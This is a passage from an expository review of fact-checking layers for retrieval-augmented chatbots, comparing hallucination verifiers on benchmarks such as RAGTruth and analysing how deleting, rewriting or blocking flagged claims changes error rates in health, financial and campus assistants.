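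A prompted language model can read any of this material, including the user's question, and return a verdict with an explanation. It needs no special training, but it costs more to run and tends to raise many false alarms. It can also miss a change in certainty. Yu and colleagues found that their checker sometimes treated a hedged statement in the source as equivalent to a firm one in the answer, so "may reduce pain" could become "reduces pain" without being flagged. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medical evidence, where a passage can be relevant to a claim without justifying its scope or exact numbers.

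If a chatbot has to quote its sources, ordinary software can do part of the checking. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answer clinical questions with word-for-word quotations from guidelines. An exact text match establishes whether each quotation appears in the guidelines, and an LLM judge only has to decide whether it supports the claim.

Other verifiers check names and numbers. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract the names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and compare each with the closest passage. They measure shared words, similarity of meaning and, for numbers, the following overlap:

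numerical agreement = numbers found in both texts / distinct numbers found in either

For the claim about driving after one week, the agreement is 0 if the software compares it with the two-week driving rule. If the software instead picks the sentence about stitches, which also contains "one week", the agreement is 1 and the false claim looks supported. Jia and colleagues recomputed the scores after removing the strongest passage or the punctuation to expose such accidental matches. A correct fact can also fail this test if the documents give it only once. They then used the scores to train a language model. Their published results come from that model, so they don't measure how well the simple checks work alone.

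The remaining method tests whether a sentence depends on the documents at all. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a language model calculate how likely each word of the answer is, first with the documents in its prompt and then without them:

dependence = average over the words of [log(probability with documents) − log(probability without documents)]

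If each word about the dressing has a probability of 0.6 with the leaflet and 0.2 without it, the score is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If the words about swimming have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, the score is only 0.07, which is a reason to flag the statement. The method needs no labelled examples and works with a small model. However, it can flag standard medical advice that the leaflet fully supports, because a model that learned the advice in training will give it a high probability with or without the leaflet.

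### Accuracy on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers that six models from 2023 gave to 2,965 prompts, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The models, which include GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles and described businesses from structured data. An answer counts as faulty if human annotators marked at least one unsupported passage in it.

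Studies usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The larger version of LettuceDetect has a precision of 65.9% and a recall of 75.0% on the question-answering part, which gives an F1 of 0.70.

The table gives results for this part, which is the closest to a chatbot's work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores come from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), and the other verifiers' scores come from *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns are derived from these scores and the share of test answers labelled faulty, which Chen and colleagues' figures imply is about 18%.

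| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right, if 5% of answers are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT, a trained 8-billion-parameter model | 76.5% | 73.1% | 0.75 | 5% | 44% |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 65.9% | 75.0% | 0.70 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 48.2% | 85.6% | 0.62 | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a database | 42.8% | 92.5% | 0.59 | 27% | 15% |
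| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 35.0% | 92.5% | 0.51 | 38% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 30.1% | 97.5% | 0.46 | 50% | 9% |
| Flagging every answer | 18% | 100% | 0.31 | 100% | 5% |

Splitting each answer into claims reduced the share of sound answers that Gemini wrongly flagged from about half to 38%. In the database version, which Vukovic and colleagues designed, the model turns the documents into tables, then looks up each claim with a query. This reduced false alarms further, but when the researchers checked 50 question-answering documents by hand, the tables had captured everything in only 40 of them.

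If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were faulty, most flags from even the most precise verifier in the table would be false alarms. LettuceDetect has an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it on other answers from RAGTruth.

Finding the unsupported words in an answer is harder than recognising that the answer contains some. Across all of RAGTruth's tasks, a newer, 2-billion-parameter version of LettuceDetect trained by Kovács and colleagues scores an F1 of 0.82 for recognising such answers, but only 0.57 for finding the exact text.

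Published scores are hard to compare because verifiers differ in their training data, settings and metrics, as Mulakkayala and colleagues note of LettuceDetect and MiniCheck. Bouke avoided this by running several verifiers on the same 1,591 RAGTruth sentences, 213 of them unsupported. The results are given as AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more likely to be unsupported than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common unsupported sentences are, so it is useful for comparing verifiers but doesn't show how many false alarms an operator will get.

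A prompted model with 14 billion parameters had the highest AUC (0.85), followed by MiniCheck (0.83), AlignScore (0.79), the dependence test (0.75) and an entailment model (0.72). MiniCheck needed about one twenty-eighth of the prompted model's computation. The dependence test needed one forty-seventh when it ran on a small model, but its AUC then fell to 0.72.

### Faults that the annotators missed

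RAGTruth's labels are incomplete. Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, had two annotators independently relabel 408 of the answers. The number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then re-examined 2,675 answers, almost the whole test set. An LLM flagged 1,546 whose labels looked wrong, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. They found faults in 676 answers that the original annotators had considered sound. This raised the number of faulty answers by a factor of 1.68, which implies that about 60% of the test answers are faulty, compared with just over a third under the original labels.

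Many of the missed faults are small. One source reported that 100 people on a ship had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Of the newly marked passages, 39% are generalisations that go beyond the source, 25% are errors of number or logic, and 18% are inferences presented as fact.

Incomplete labels make a verifier's precision look worse than it is. Suppose a verifier flags 100 answers, and annotators had labelled 66 of them as faulty. Its measured precision is 66%, but if the annotators overlooked real faults in 20 of the other 34, its true precision is 86%. Recall can look better than it is, because faults missed by both the annotators and the verifier are not counted.

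Both effects appear in the results for LettuceDetect. With the original labels, the larger version's precision averages 74% and its recall 73% across the three tasks. With the new labels for 2,675 answers, Yu and colleagues measured 91% precision and 55% recall, but part of the change arises because they pooled the tasks instead of averaging them. On the 408 answers from Blue Guardrails, recall was only 23%.

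The new labels also make F1 a poor guide. Yu and colleagues' checker had the highest F1 on the larger set, 0.85, compared with 0.72 for Vectara's commercial detector and 0.68 for LettuceDetect. But when 60% of answers are faulty, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.75, higher than either of those two detectors. Yu and colleagues' checker caught 92% of the faulty answers but wrongly flagged nearly 40% of the sound ones, while LettuceDetect wrongly flagged about 8%. An operator whose chatbot is usually right might well prefer LettuceDetect.

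The relabelling may also favour verifiers built on language models, since a language model selected the answers that the researchers reviewed. But the researchers also checked 70 of the answers the model had not selected and found that more than 98% of the labels were right.

People find it difficult to judge whether a statement is supported, so even careful annotation leaves some errors. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds for a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, which includes documents of up to 94,000 characters. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six opinions on each sentence.

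Using an LLM's labels instead of human ones can badly inflate the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a few worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels on TRIVIA+ and 0.93 against labels from an LLM judge.

### Health and other specialised text

Bouke ran the same verifiers on RAGBench, a collection of question-answering tests. Most of the sample came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Every verifier did worse on this sample than on RAGTruth. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, along with results on summaries of city council and other public meetings.

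| Verifier | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | RAGBench (mostly medical research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 14-billion-parameter model | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| MiniCheck | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| AlignScore | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Dependence on the documents | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Entailment model | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Document length may be a cause as well as the subject. RAGBench had the longest documents, and the test cut off the end of the text in about a quarter of cases, which could have removed the evidence for a supported sentence.

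Verifiers seem to do worse with longer documents. On TRIVIA+, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.71 with documents of under 1,000 characters and 0.62 with documents of more than 5,000. For a model that Chen and colleagues had trained as a detector, F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. An operator might therefore get better results by giving the verifier a few well-chosen passages instead of a whole handbook.

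A test on drug information gave even weaker results, although the company that ran it sells one of the tools tested. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* used 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered them from European Medicines Agency documents, producing 483 answers. Six existing tools, including services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, classified 53.6% to 62.3% of the answers correctly, while the company's own product scored 94.4%.

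Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time. Never flagging an answer would therefore be right about 55% of the time. The best of the six tools beat that 55% by only about seven percentage points, and the worst did not beat it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to three of the tools, because the company set their thresholds to maximise F1, which can lower accuracy. However, the three outside tools that locate individual faults had F1 scores of only 22% to 24%.

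Some products are also unsuitable for certain chatbots. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists question answering and summarisation as supported uses of Amazon's verifier, but the verifier's "classic" tier does not support conversation.

Stronger models can do much better when they receive the right passage. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether cited references supported 200 claims from medical guideline text. Its verdicts agreed closely with the majority vote of three senior medical experts (kappa 0.79). A verifier in a chatbot has a harder task because the chatbot's search may have returned the wrong passage. On the campus policy assistant described earlier, GPT-5.4 agreed less with human raters about groundedness (kappa 0.40).

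Training a detector on the kind of text it will check can help. On the programming answers, the older LettuceDetect had an F1 of 0.17 for locating faulty text, while the new version, which Kovács and colleagues trained partly on such answers, reached 0.60. A hospital could in principle train a detector on its own leaflets, but it would need many labelled examples. Kovács and colleagues made theirs by having a language model insert small errors into correct answers.

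Inserted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a benchmark where a language model had written wrong answers on request, and the detector achieved an F1 of 0.996. The same method reached only 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors had occurred naturally. An operator who tests a verifier only on inserted errors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it detects natural ones.

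Adding labelled examples to a prompt takes fewer resources than training, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which covers Vectara's own detector, found that human-labelled examples made an LLM judge substantially better than existing methods. When Chen and colleagues added three examples that their judge had previously got wrong, its F1 on TRIVIA+ stayed at 0.69.

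### What a perfect verifier would still get wrong

These scores all measure whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A perfect verifier would still pass the 48-hour advice on dressings if the leaflet were out of date, and would flag the swimming advice even if it were true.

Suppose a chatbot's drafts contain 100 statements, of which 6 are false. The model invented 4 of these and copied 2 from an outdated page in its source documents. Another 5 statements are true but absent from the documents. A verifier that perfectly detects unsupported statements would flag 9, the 4 invented ones and the 5 true ones absent from the documents. If the fact-checking layer deletes all 9, the error rate falls from 6% to 2.2% (2 of 91), but users lose 5 correct statements.

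Fact-checking layers can also make errors when source documents conflict. If an old leaflet and a new one in the collection give different advice, an answer supported by one will contradict the other on that point. Yu and colleagues found that their checker can flag faithful answers when the retrieved text contains such conflicts. Even a better checker cannot determine which leaflet is right unless the text makes that clear. The hospital can resolve the conflict by removing the old leaflet, and it can stop the false alarm about swimming by adding the advice to the new one.

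## What happens when flagged statements are deleted, rewritten or blocked?

In the hernia example, the verifier flagged the advice to drive after one week and to swim after three. The fact-checking layer could block the whole answer, delete the two claims, replace the driving claim with the leaflet's own sentence, or have a model rewrite it. Blocking and deletion lower the error rate by withholding text, including correct text when the verifier is wrong. Rewriting keeps more of the answer but can turn a correct statement into a false one.

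### What blocking leaves behind

The error rate after blocking depends on three numbers: the share of drafts that are faulty (p), the share of faulty drafts that the verifier flags (r, its recall), and the share of sound drafts that it flags by mistake (f). Users receive the faulty drafts that the verifier misses, p(1 − r), and the sound drafts that it passes, (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the faulty share of that total:

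residual error rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

At Leiden University, Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a detector built on Llama 2 and ran it on 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth. Comparing its verdicts with the human annotations gives these counts:

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 740 | 176 | 916 |
| Passed | 203 | 1,581 | 1,784 |
| Total | 943 | 1,757 | 2,700 |

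The detector flags 740 of the 943 faulty answers (78.5%) and wrongly flags 176 of the 1,757 sound ones (10%). Blocking every flagged answer would cut the share of faulty answers from 34.9% to 11.4% (203 of 1,784), and users would receive an answer to 66% of their questions. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test blocking, so these results are calculated from their counts.

Most specialised chatbots probably start from an error rate below 34.9%. The next table shows results for other starting error rates, using the same recall and false-flag rate.

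| Faulty drafts | Residual error rate | Questions answered | Share of blocked answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9% | 11.4% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 76% | 34% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 87% | 71% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 89% | 93% |

In 1,000 drafts with an initial error rate of 5%, the layer would block 39 of the 50 faulty drafts and 95 of the 950 sound ones. When errors are rare, the error rate among the remaining answers is roughly the initial rate multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − f), where r is the share of faulty drafts blocked and f is the share of sound drafts blocked. For this detector, the multiplier is 0.24, so blocking cuts the error rate by about three quarters whether the chatbot starts at 5% or 1%. But it also blocks about a tenth of the sound answers in both cases, so it withholds far more sound answers per prevented error when the initial error rate is low.

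A more sensitive verifier lowers the remaining error rate further but blocks more answers. If the error rate before checking were 5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, the most sensitive verifier in the earlier RAGTruth comparison, would reduce it to about 0.3%, but users would receive answers to only 48% of their questions. RAG-HAT, the most precise verifier in that comparison, would reduce it to about 1.5% and let through 92% of answers.

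All these figures assume that r and f stay the same when the chatbot changes, which is doubtful. A better chatbot probably makes subtler errors, which a verifier would miss more often. The Leiden detector also had favourable conditions, since it was trained on other RAGTruth answers and came from the best of five training runs, one of which failed.

The share of faulty answers that reach users also depends on how the answers are labelled. Yu and colleagues later found faults in 676 answers that had been labelled sound. The Leiden detector flagged only 176 of all the answers labelled sound, so at least 500 of the faulty ones would have reached users. By this stricter standard, more than a third of the delivered answers would contain a fault, though often a minor one.

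### Deletion, replacement and rewriting on the same answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues used the 916 flagged answers to compare three less drastic remedies. Software split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a prompted Qwen-2.5 model with 32 billion parameters estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims below 0.5, of which there were 3,014, went to one of these treatments:

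- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Replacement** substitutes the source fragment that shares the most words with the claim. If that fragment fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
- **Rewriting** has a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The check rejects new text that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and then runs the verifier on it again.

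One answer about a criminal case stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the statement removed both facts, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison". In another case, the verifier rejected a description of a restaurant's ambience as classy and casual, and the system replaced it with a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supports the replacement, but the replacement makes a different point. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and lists the same weakness in an earlier rewriting method, where supported edits can change the answer's intended meaning.

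Three LLM judges then checked each version for unsupported content. The table shows the share of the 916 answers in which each judge found any.

| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text retained | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

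Deletion removed the most unsupported content and rewriting the least according to all three judge models, but the size of the effect varied widely. Deletion lowered the faulty share by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen's figure may be too favourable, because the same Qwen model was the verifier that chose which claims to delete.

The rewriting results also come from a mixture of treatments. The smaller model proposed rewrites for 1,686 of the 3,014 flagged claims, and only 913 passed the check. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642, more than half of those flagged. A system that accepted more rewrites would retain more text and probably more errors.

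None of the judges' percentages is a good estimate of the true error rate. Before any repair, the judges found faults in 74%, 78% and 98% of the 176 answers that human annotators had considered sound. Some of those faults may be real, since the annotators missed many, but Gemma's verdicts hardly distinguish one answer from another.

The human annotations give a second way to measure the effect of deletion. Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 of the claims to the annotated text, and 1,206 of them (17.4%) contained something unsupported. The verifier flagged 1,035 of those and 1,549 others, a precision of 0.401. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the unsupported share from 17.4% to 3.9% (171 of 4,337), but it would also remove 27% of the claims in which annotators found no fault (1,549 of 5,715).

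That is a large improvement in the remaining claims, and it looks quite different from the judges' results. The 171 missed claims can affect at most 171 of the 916 answers (19%), whereas even the most lenient judge found faults in 54% after deletion. The 19% leaves out about 1,000 claims that could not be matched to the annotations, so the true figure by the annotators' standard could be somewhat higher.

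Lowering the verifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 would keep 451 of the wrongly deleted claims but let through 83 more unsupported ones, about one for every five kept. An operator would have to decide whether that is acceptable based on what the claims are about, since keeping five harmless sentences about a restaurant does not justify letting through one wrong dose.

Wrong flags also damage answers that needed no repair. The detector flagged 176 sound answers, and the system edited 83.5% of them. With deletion, each edited answer lost an average of 2.7 claims. The edited answers made up about 8% of all the sound answers in the test set, because the detector had let most sound answers through. Running the claim-by-claim verifier on every answer, without a detector first, would probably alter many more sound answers.

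Only 134 of the 916 answers came from RAGTruth's question-answering task. On those, the Qwen judge found faults in 87% of the original answers, 39% after deletion and 53% after rewriting. The verifier also had lower confidence on this task and sent half of the claims for repair, compared with about a third in news summaries.

The experiment did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful or complete. Text retention is a poor substitute, since the irrelevant sentence about the menu counts as retained. An answer that has lost its most important sentence could also score well.

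### Deletion with a target error rate

Developers can use a method called conformal filtering to choose a deletion cut-off that meets a stated target, for example that 95% of answers should contain no unsupported claim. The developer collects a calibration set of answers whose claims are already labelled as supported or unsupported, and scores every claim for how well the retrieved passages support it. For each answer, the developer records the highest score that any unsupported claim received. The developer then sets the cut-off high enough to remove all the unsupported claims in the required share of calibration answers.

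With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the cut-off is the highest score given to any unsupported claim in those answers, so a single high-scoring error can raise the cut-off for every future answer.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the method with GPT-6 Luna on three sets of 60 questions. They repeatedly divided each set into 30 calibration and 30 test questions and averaged the results. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

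| Question set and target | Questions still answered | Delivered answers that are fully supported | Questions with a fully supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no filter | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Natural Questions, 80% target | 79% | 78% | 62% |
| Natural Questions, 95% target | 17% | 89% | 15% |
| TriviaQA, no filter | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| TriviaQA, 80% target | 98% | 86% | 84% |
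| TriviaQA, 95% target | 51% | 96% | 49% |

On Natural Questions, the milder target reduced the share of delivered answers with an unsupported claim from 35% to 22%, while the share of questions that received a fully supported answer fell by only three percentage points. The strict target removed almost everything, but its rate of fully supported answers was still about 98% by the method's own measure, which counts an empty answer as fully supported.

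An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), contains a starker example. At the 95% target, GPT-4o mini had a headline rate of 96.4% on Natural Questions, but only 9.7% of questions still received an answer, and 28% of those answers contained an unsupported claim.

The scoring method probably accounts for part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by how similar its embedding was to that of a passage. This shows whether the two are about the same subject but is a weak test of whether the passage supports the claim. A false driving rule and the true one would receive nearly the same score. Rehman and Yeh also used the same model to write the answers and to label the claims.

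Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also found that the statistical guarantee fails when real questions differ from the calibration set or when misleading material appears. So a hospital that calibrated its filter on questions about surgery could not rely on the same cut-off for questions about medicines.

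### Rewriting can repair an error or create one

Rewriting needs a different formula because the answer stays in the total. Let s be the share of flagged errors that rewriting repairs, and b the share of wrongly flagged correct claims that it breaks. With p, r and f now referring to claims, the error rate after rewriting is:

p(1 − r × s) + (1 − p) × f × b

The errors that remain after flagged statements are rewritten include those that the verifier missed or the rewriter failed to repair, and correct claims that the layer turned into errors. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derived this result and tested it on four models with more than 500 prompts about chemicals and materials.

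One system extracts each molecular formula from a model's answer and looks it up in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. If the two don't match, it gives the model the database value and asks it to answer again. Among the formulas that the software could read, this cut the error rate from 22% to 4%. The check caught 82% of the errors, and the model corrected 97% of those. These rates imply a remaining error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, close to the measured result.

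The gain was largest for the weakest model. Qwen3-235B went from 46% to 1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 0%. A chatbot that makes almost no errors has little to gain from correction, which can still introduce errors. Polat and colleagues saw small losses of this kind when strong models answered questions about physical constants.

A check had to supply the correct value to improve accuracy. For formation energies, a measure of a material's stability, the database check caught only 19% of errors. Adding a second detector, which flagged a value when the model gave different ones on repeated attempts, raised this to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector could not supply the correct value, so only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

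When asked to criticise their own formation-energy answers without any outside source, models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. Telling a model which words are faulty may help a little. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Llama 2 7B revised 450 of its RAGTruth answers. It changed 29 from faulty to sound when given only a detector's verdict, and 36 when also given the suspect words. Another version of the same detector counted these changes, so the count may overlook errors that both versions miss.

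Even an authoritative database can trigger wrong corrections. Polat and colleagues' checker initially flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. The models were right in 107 of these cases because they had given experimental values, while the database held values from a type of calculation known to underestimate band gaps. A chatbot's approved sources can cause the same problem if two documents measure the same thing differently, for example if one gives a deadline in working days and the other in calendar days.

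### When the verifier is wrong

Checking a claim against text is harder than looking it up in a database, and the verifier's mistakes affect the rewriting. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured the consequences with 160 questions about European heart disease guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then compared each claim with five guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the verifier judged contradicted, for up to three rounds. Each question was run three times with each of four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers.

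The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier flagged in the first round, and a physician confirmed the real errors. Only 284 of the flags (47%) were correct. Another 235 claims agreed with the guideline, and the verifier had flagged them by mistake. The other 87 claims followed a different source or another edition of the guideline.

Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs. Grouping them leaves 59 errors and 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the errors and made another 8 more defensible by weakening them, but it turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into false ones. The correction step itself introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in final answers.

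These rates allow a rough comparison of rewriting with blocking. Suppose the initial error rate is 5% and the verifier has the Leiden detector's recall and false-flag rate. A careful rewriter might fix 97% of flagged errors, as in the molecular formula test, and introduce errors into 4% of the correct claims it receives. A weaker one might fix 78% and introduce errors into 20%, as in the cardiology study.

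| Action on flags | Error rate afterwards | Content delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 100% |
| Blocking or deletion | 1.2% | 87% |
| Careful rewriting | 1.6% | 100% |
| Weaker rewriting | 3.8% | 100% |

The table is only an illustration, because it treats claims and whole answers alike and combines rates from different subjects, but it shows why the quality of the rewriter matters. With the weaker rewriter, the layer would have introduced half of the remaining errors. This rewriter would make the chatbot less accurate if fewer than about 3% of its claims were wrong to begin with. For the careful rewriter, that threshold is about 0.5%.

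Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, counting only errors that the verifier still flagged at the end. To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

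This would mean that about 450 of the 14,274 claims accepted in the experiment were wrong. If each was in a different answer, almost a quarter of the answers would contain one. The share would be lower if some answers contained several errors, but it could easily be many times the reported 1.7%. The five errors the physician found were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

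A second check could help decide which claims a person should review. GPT-5.4 rechecked a sample of 300 accepted claims and gave a different verdict on 11. The physician found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 chosen from the rest. Running the whole process three times also raised the share of known errors caught from about 40% to between 71% and 80%. But an operator who rewrote every claim flagged in any run would also act on more wrong flags, so extra runs may be more useful for choosing claims to review than for correcting them automatically.

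### Separating the effect of checking from better searching

A system with a fact-checking layer often has a better search component too, so comparing it with an ordinary chatbot cannot show which part reduced the errors. To avoid this problem, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, gave the competing systems the same retrieved documents as their own system. Any remaining difference cannot come from finding better evidence.

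FinGround answers questions about companies' financial reports. It splits a draft answer into claims and sorts them into six types, including dates, comparisons and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, it identifies the formula, finds the inputs in the report's tables and repeats the arithmetic. A model then rewrites claims that the report contradicts or does not support, and adds citations to the relevant paragraph or table cell.

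The table gives the results on FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports. GPT-4o was the strongest competitor.

| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround, deleting flagged claims | 3.6% | 70.2% |
| FinGround, rewriting flagged claims | 3.6% | 75.1% |

When both systems used the same documents, 3.6% of FinGround's claims were unsupported, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's, a reduction of 68%. If the documents had not been kept the same, the reduction would have appeared to be 81%, or 15 percentage points. Better searching accounts for 7.3 of those points, and checking and rewriting account for the other 7.7.

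However, the 68% fall in unsupported claims did not come with more correct answers. GPT-4o with the same documents answered 75.8% of questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. FinGround removed unsupported statements from around the answer more often than it corrected a wrong answer. This could still help a financial analyst who relies on the surrounding figures.

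The 3.6% may also be too low. Guo and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if it is judged "contradicted" or "unverifiable", and FinGround's verifier uses the same verdicts to choose claims for rewriting. If a similar model did the counting, it would tend to miss the same errors as the verifier. In a separate test on wrong numbers within 5% of the true value, the verifier caught only 71%.

Deleting flagged claims instead of rewriting them lowered the share of correct answers by 4.9 percentage points on FinQA, 5.6 on a second set of financial questions and 9.5 on a third, which had only 150 questions. Deletion can remove the figure the user asked for. Unlike in the Leiden experiment, rewriting left no more unsupported claims than deletion did, possibly because the rewriter could use the recalculated figures and table cells.

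Even so, the identical rates are surprising, because a review of 300 rewritten claims found that rewriting had introduced an error into 4.1% of them. In one example, the draft gave the improvement in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. The correct figure was 1.1, but the rewriter changed it to 1.2. New errors appeared in 4.1% of answers with one rewritten claim and 14.3% of those with three or more. Writing the whole answer again seemed to reduce the 14.3% to 8.6%, but the sample was too small to be sure.

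*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) tests a more general system, but without a control for searching. The system is built around Llama 3.1 8B, which answers from memory if it seems confident enough. Otherwise, the system searches trusted sites, removes irrelevant passages, drafts an answer and checks its claims. If the draft scores too low, the system searches the wider web and tries again. If that also fails, it apologises.

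An LLM judge preferred the pipeline's answer to one that Llama wrote without any documents in 62% of 586 comparisons. Another 64 planned comparisons failed when they reached the search service's usage limit. The comparison cannot show whether fact-checking helped, because the competing model had no search. It also measured preference rather than error rates. Haque and colleagues did not test the pipeline without the checking step or measure how often the unaided model made unsupported claims.

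The pipeline's checks appear to let many unsupported claims through. On four of the five question sets, 14% to 33% of the claims in its answers lacked support in the retrieved passages. The fifth set contained many questions with false premises, including one about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. The search found reports of Argentina's 2022 victory, and the pipeline confirmed a second win, although Messi had won only one.

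## What do tests of complete health and campus assistants show?

Unlike the FinGround test, tests of complete health and campus assistants rarely separate the effect of checking from that of searching. Most score the whole assistant on a few dozen to a few hundred questions, so they can't show what a topic filter or fact-checking layer contributed. The few that change one component at a time mostly concern safety rules. Only one, from the University of South Carolina, had people count unsupported claims with and without a safeguard, and they reviewed 20 answers for each setting.

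### Carolina Guide

*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about their university's academic policies. Before the assistant searches, one component refuses requests for course recommendations, personal data or speculation about policy. After the model drafts an answer, another component checks it for the same kinds of violation. It corrects minor ones and replaces the draft with a refusal if it finds a major one. Every substantive answer must also cite at least one source. The software takes the citation details from the university's database, so the model can't invent a document.

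The safety test had 30 questions. The assistant refused 12 of the 14 unsafe ones and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones. Torkian and Zhou left out the remaining question because the assistant refused it only after a failed search. Because the test had only 15 harmless questions, the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The results also don't show whether the check before drafting or the one after it stopped the 12 unsafe requests.

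One of the two misses was a request for speculation. The other was a question about the university's Aiken campus. The search returned the Columbia campus's rules, and neither check detected the mismatch. This second miss is more worrying for accuracy, because a student could receive a real, correctly cited rule that does not apply to them.

Torkian and Zhou tested the citation requirement separately on 60 questions, and two annotators reviewed 20 answers at each setting.

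| Citations required | Questions refused | Reviewed answers with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 2 of 20 |
| At least one | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 0 of 20 |
| At least three | 6 of 60 (10.0%) | 0 of 20 |

This comparison isolates one safeguard but is too small to show an effect. The p-value for 2 in 20 against 0 in 20 is 0.49, so a gap this large would arise about half the time even if the requirement did nothing. Zero in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

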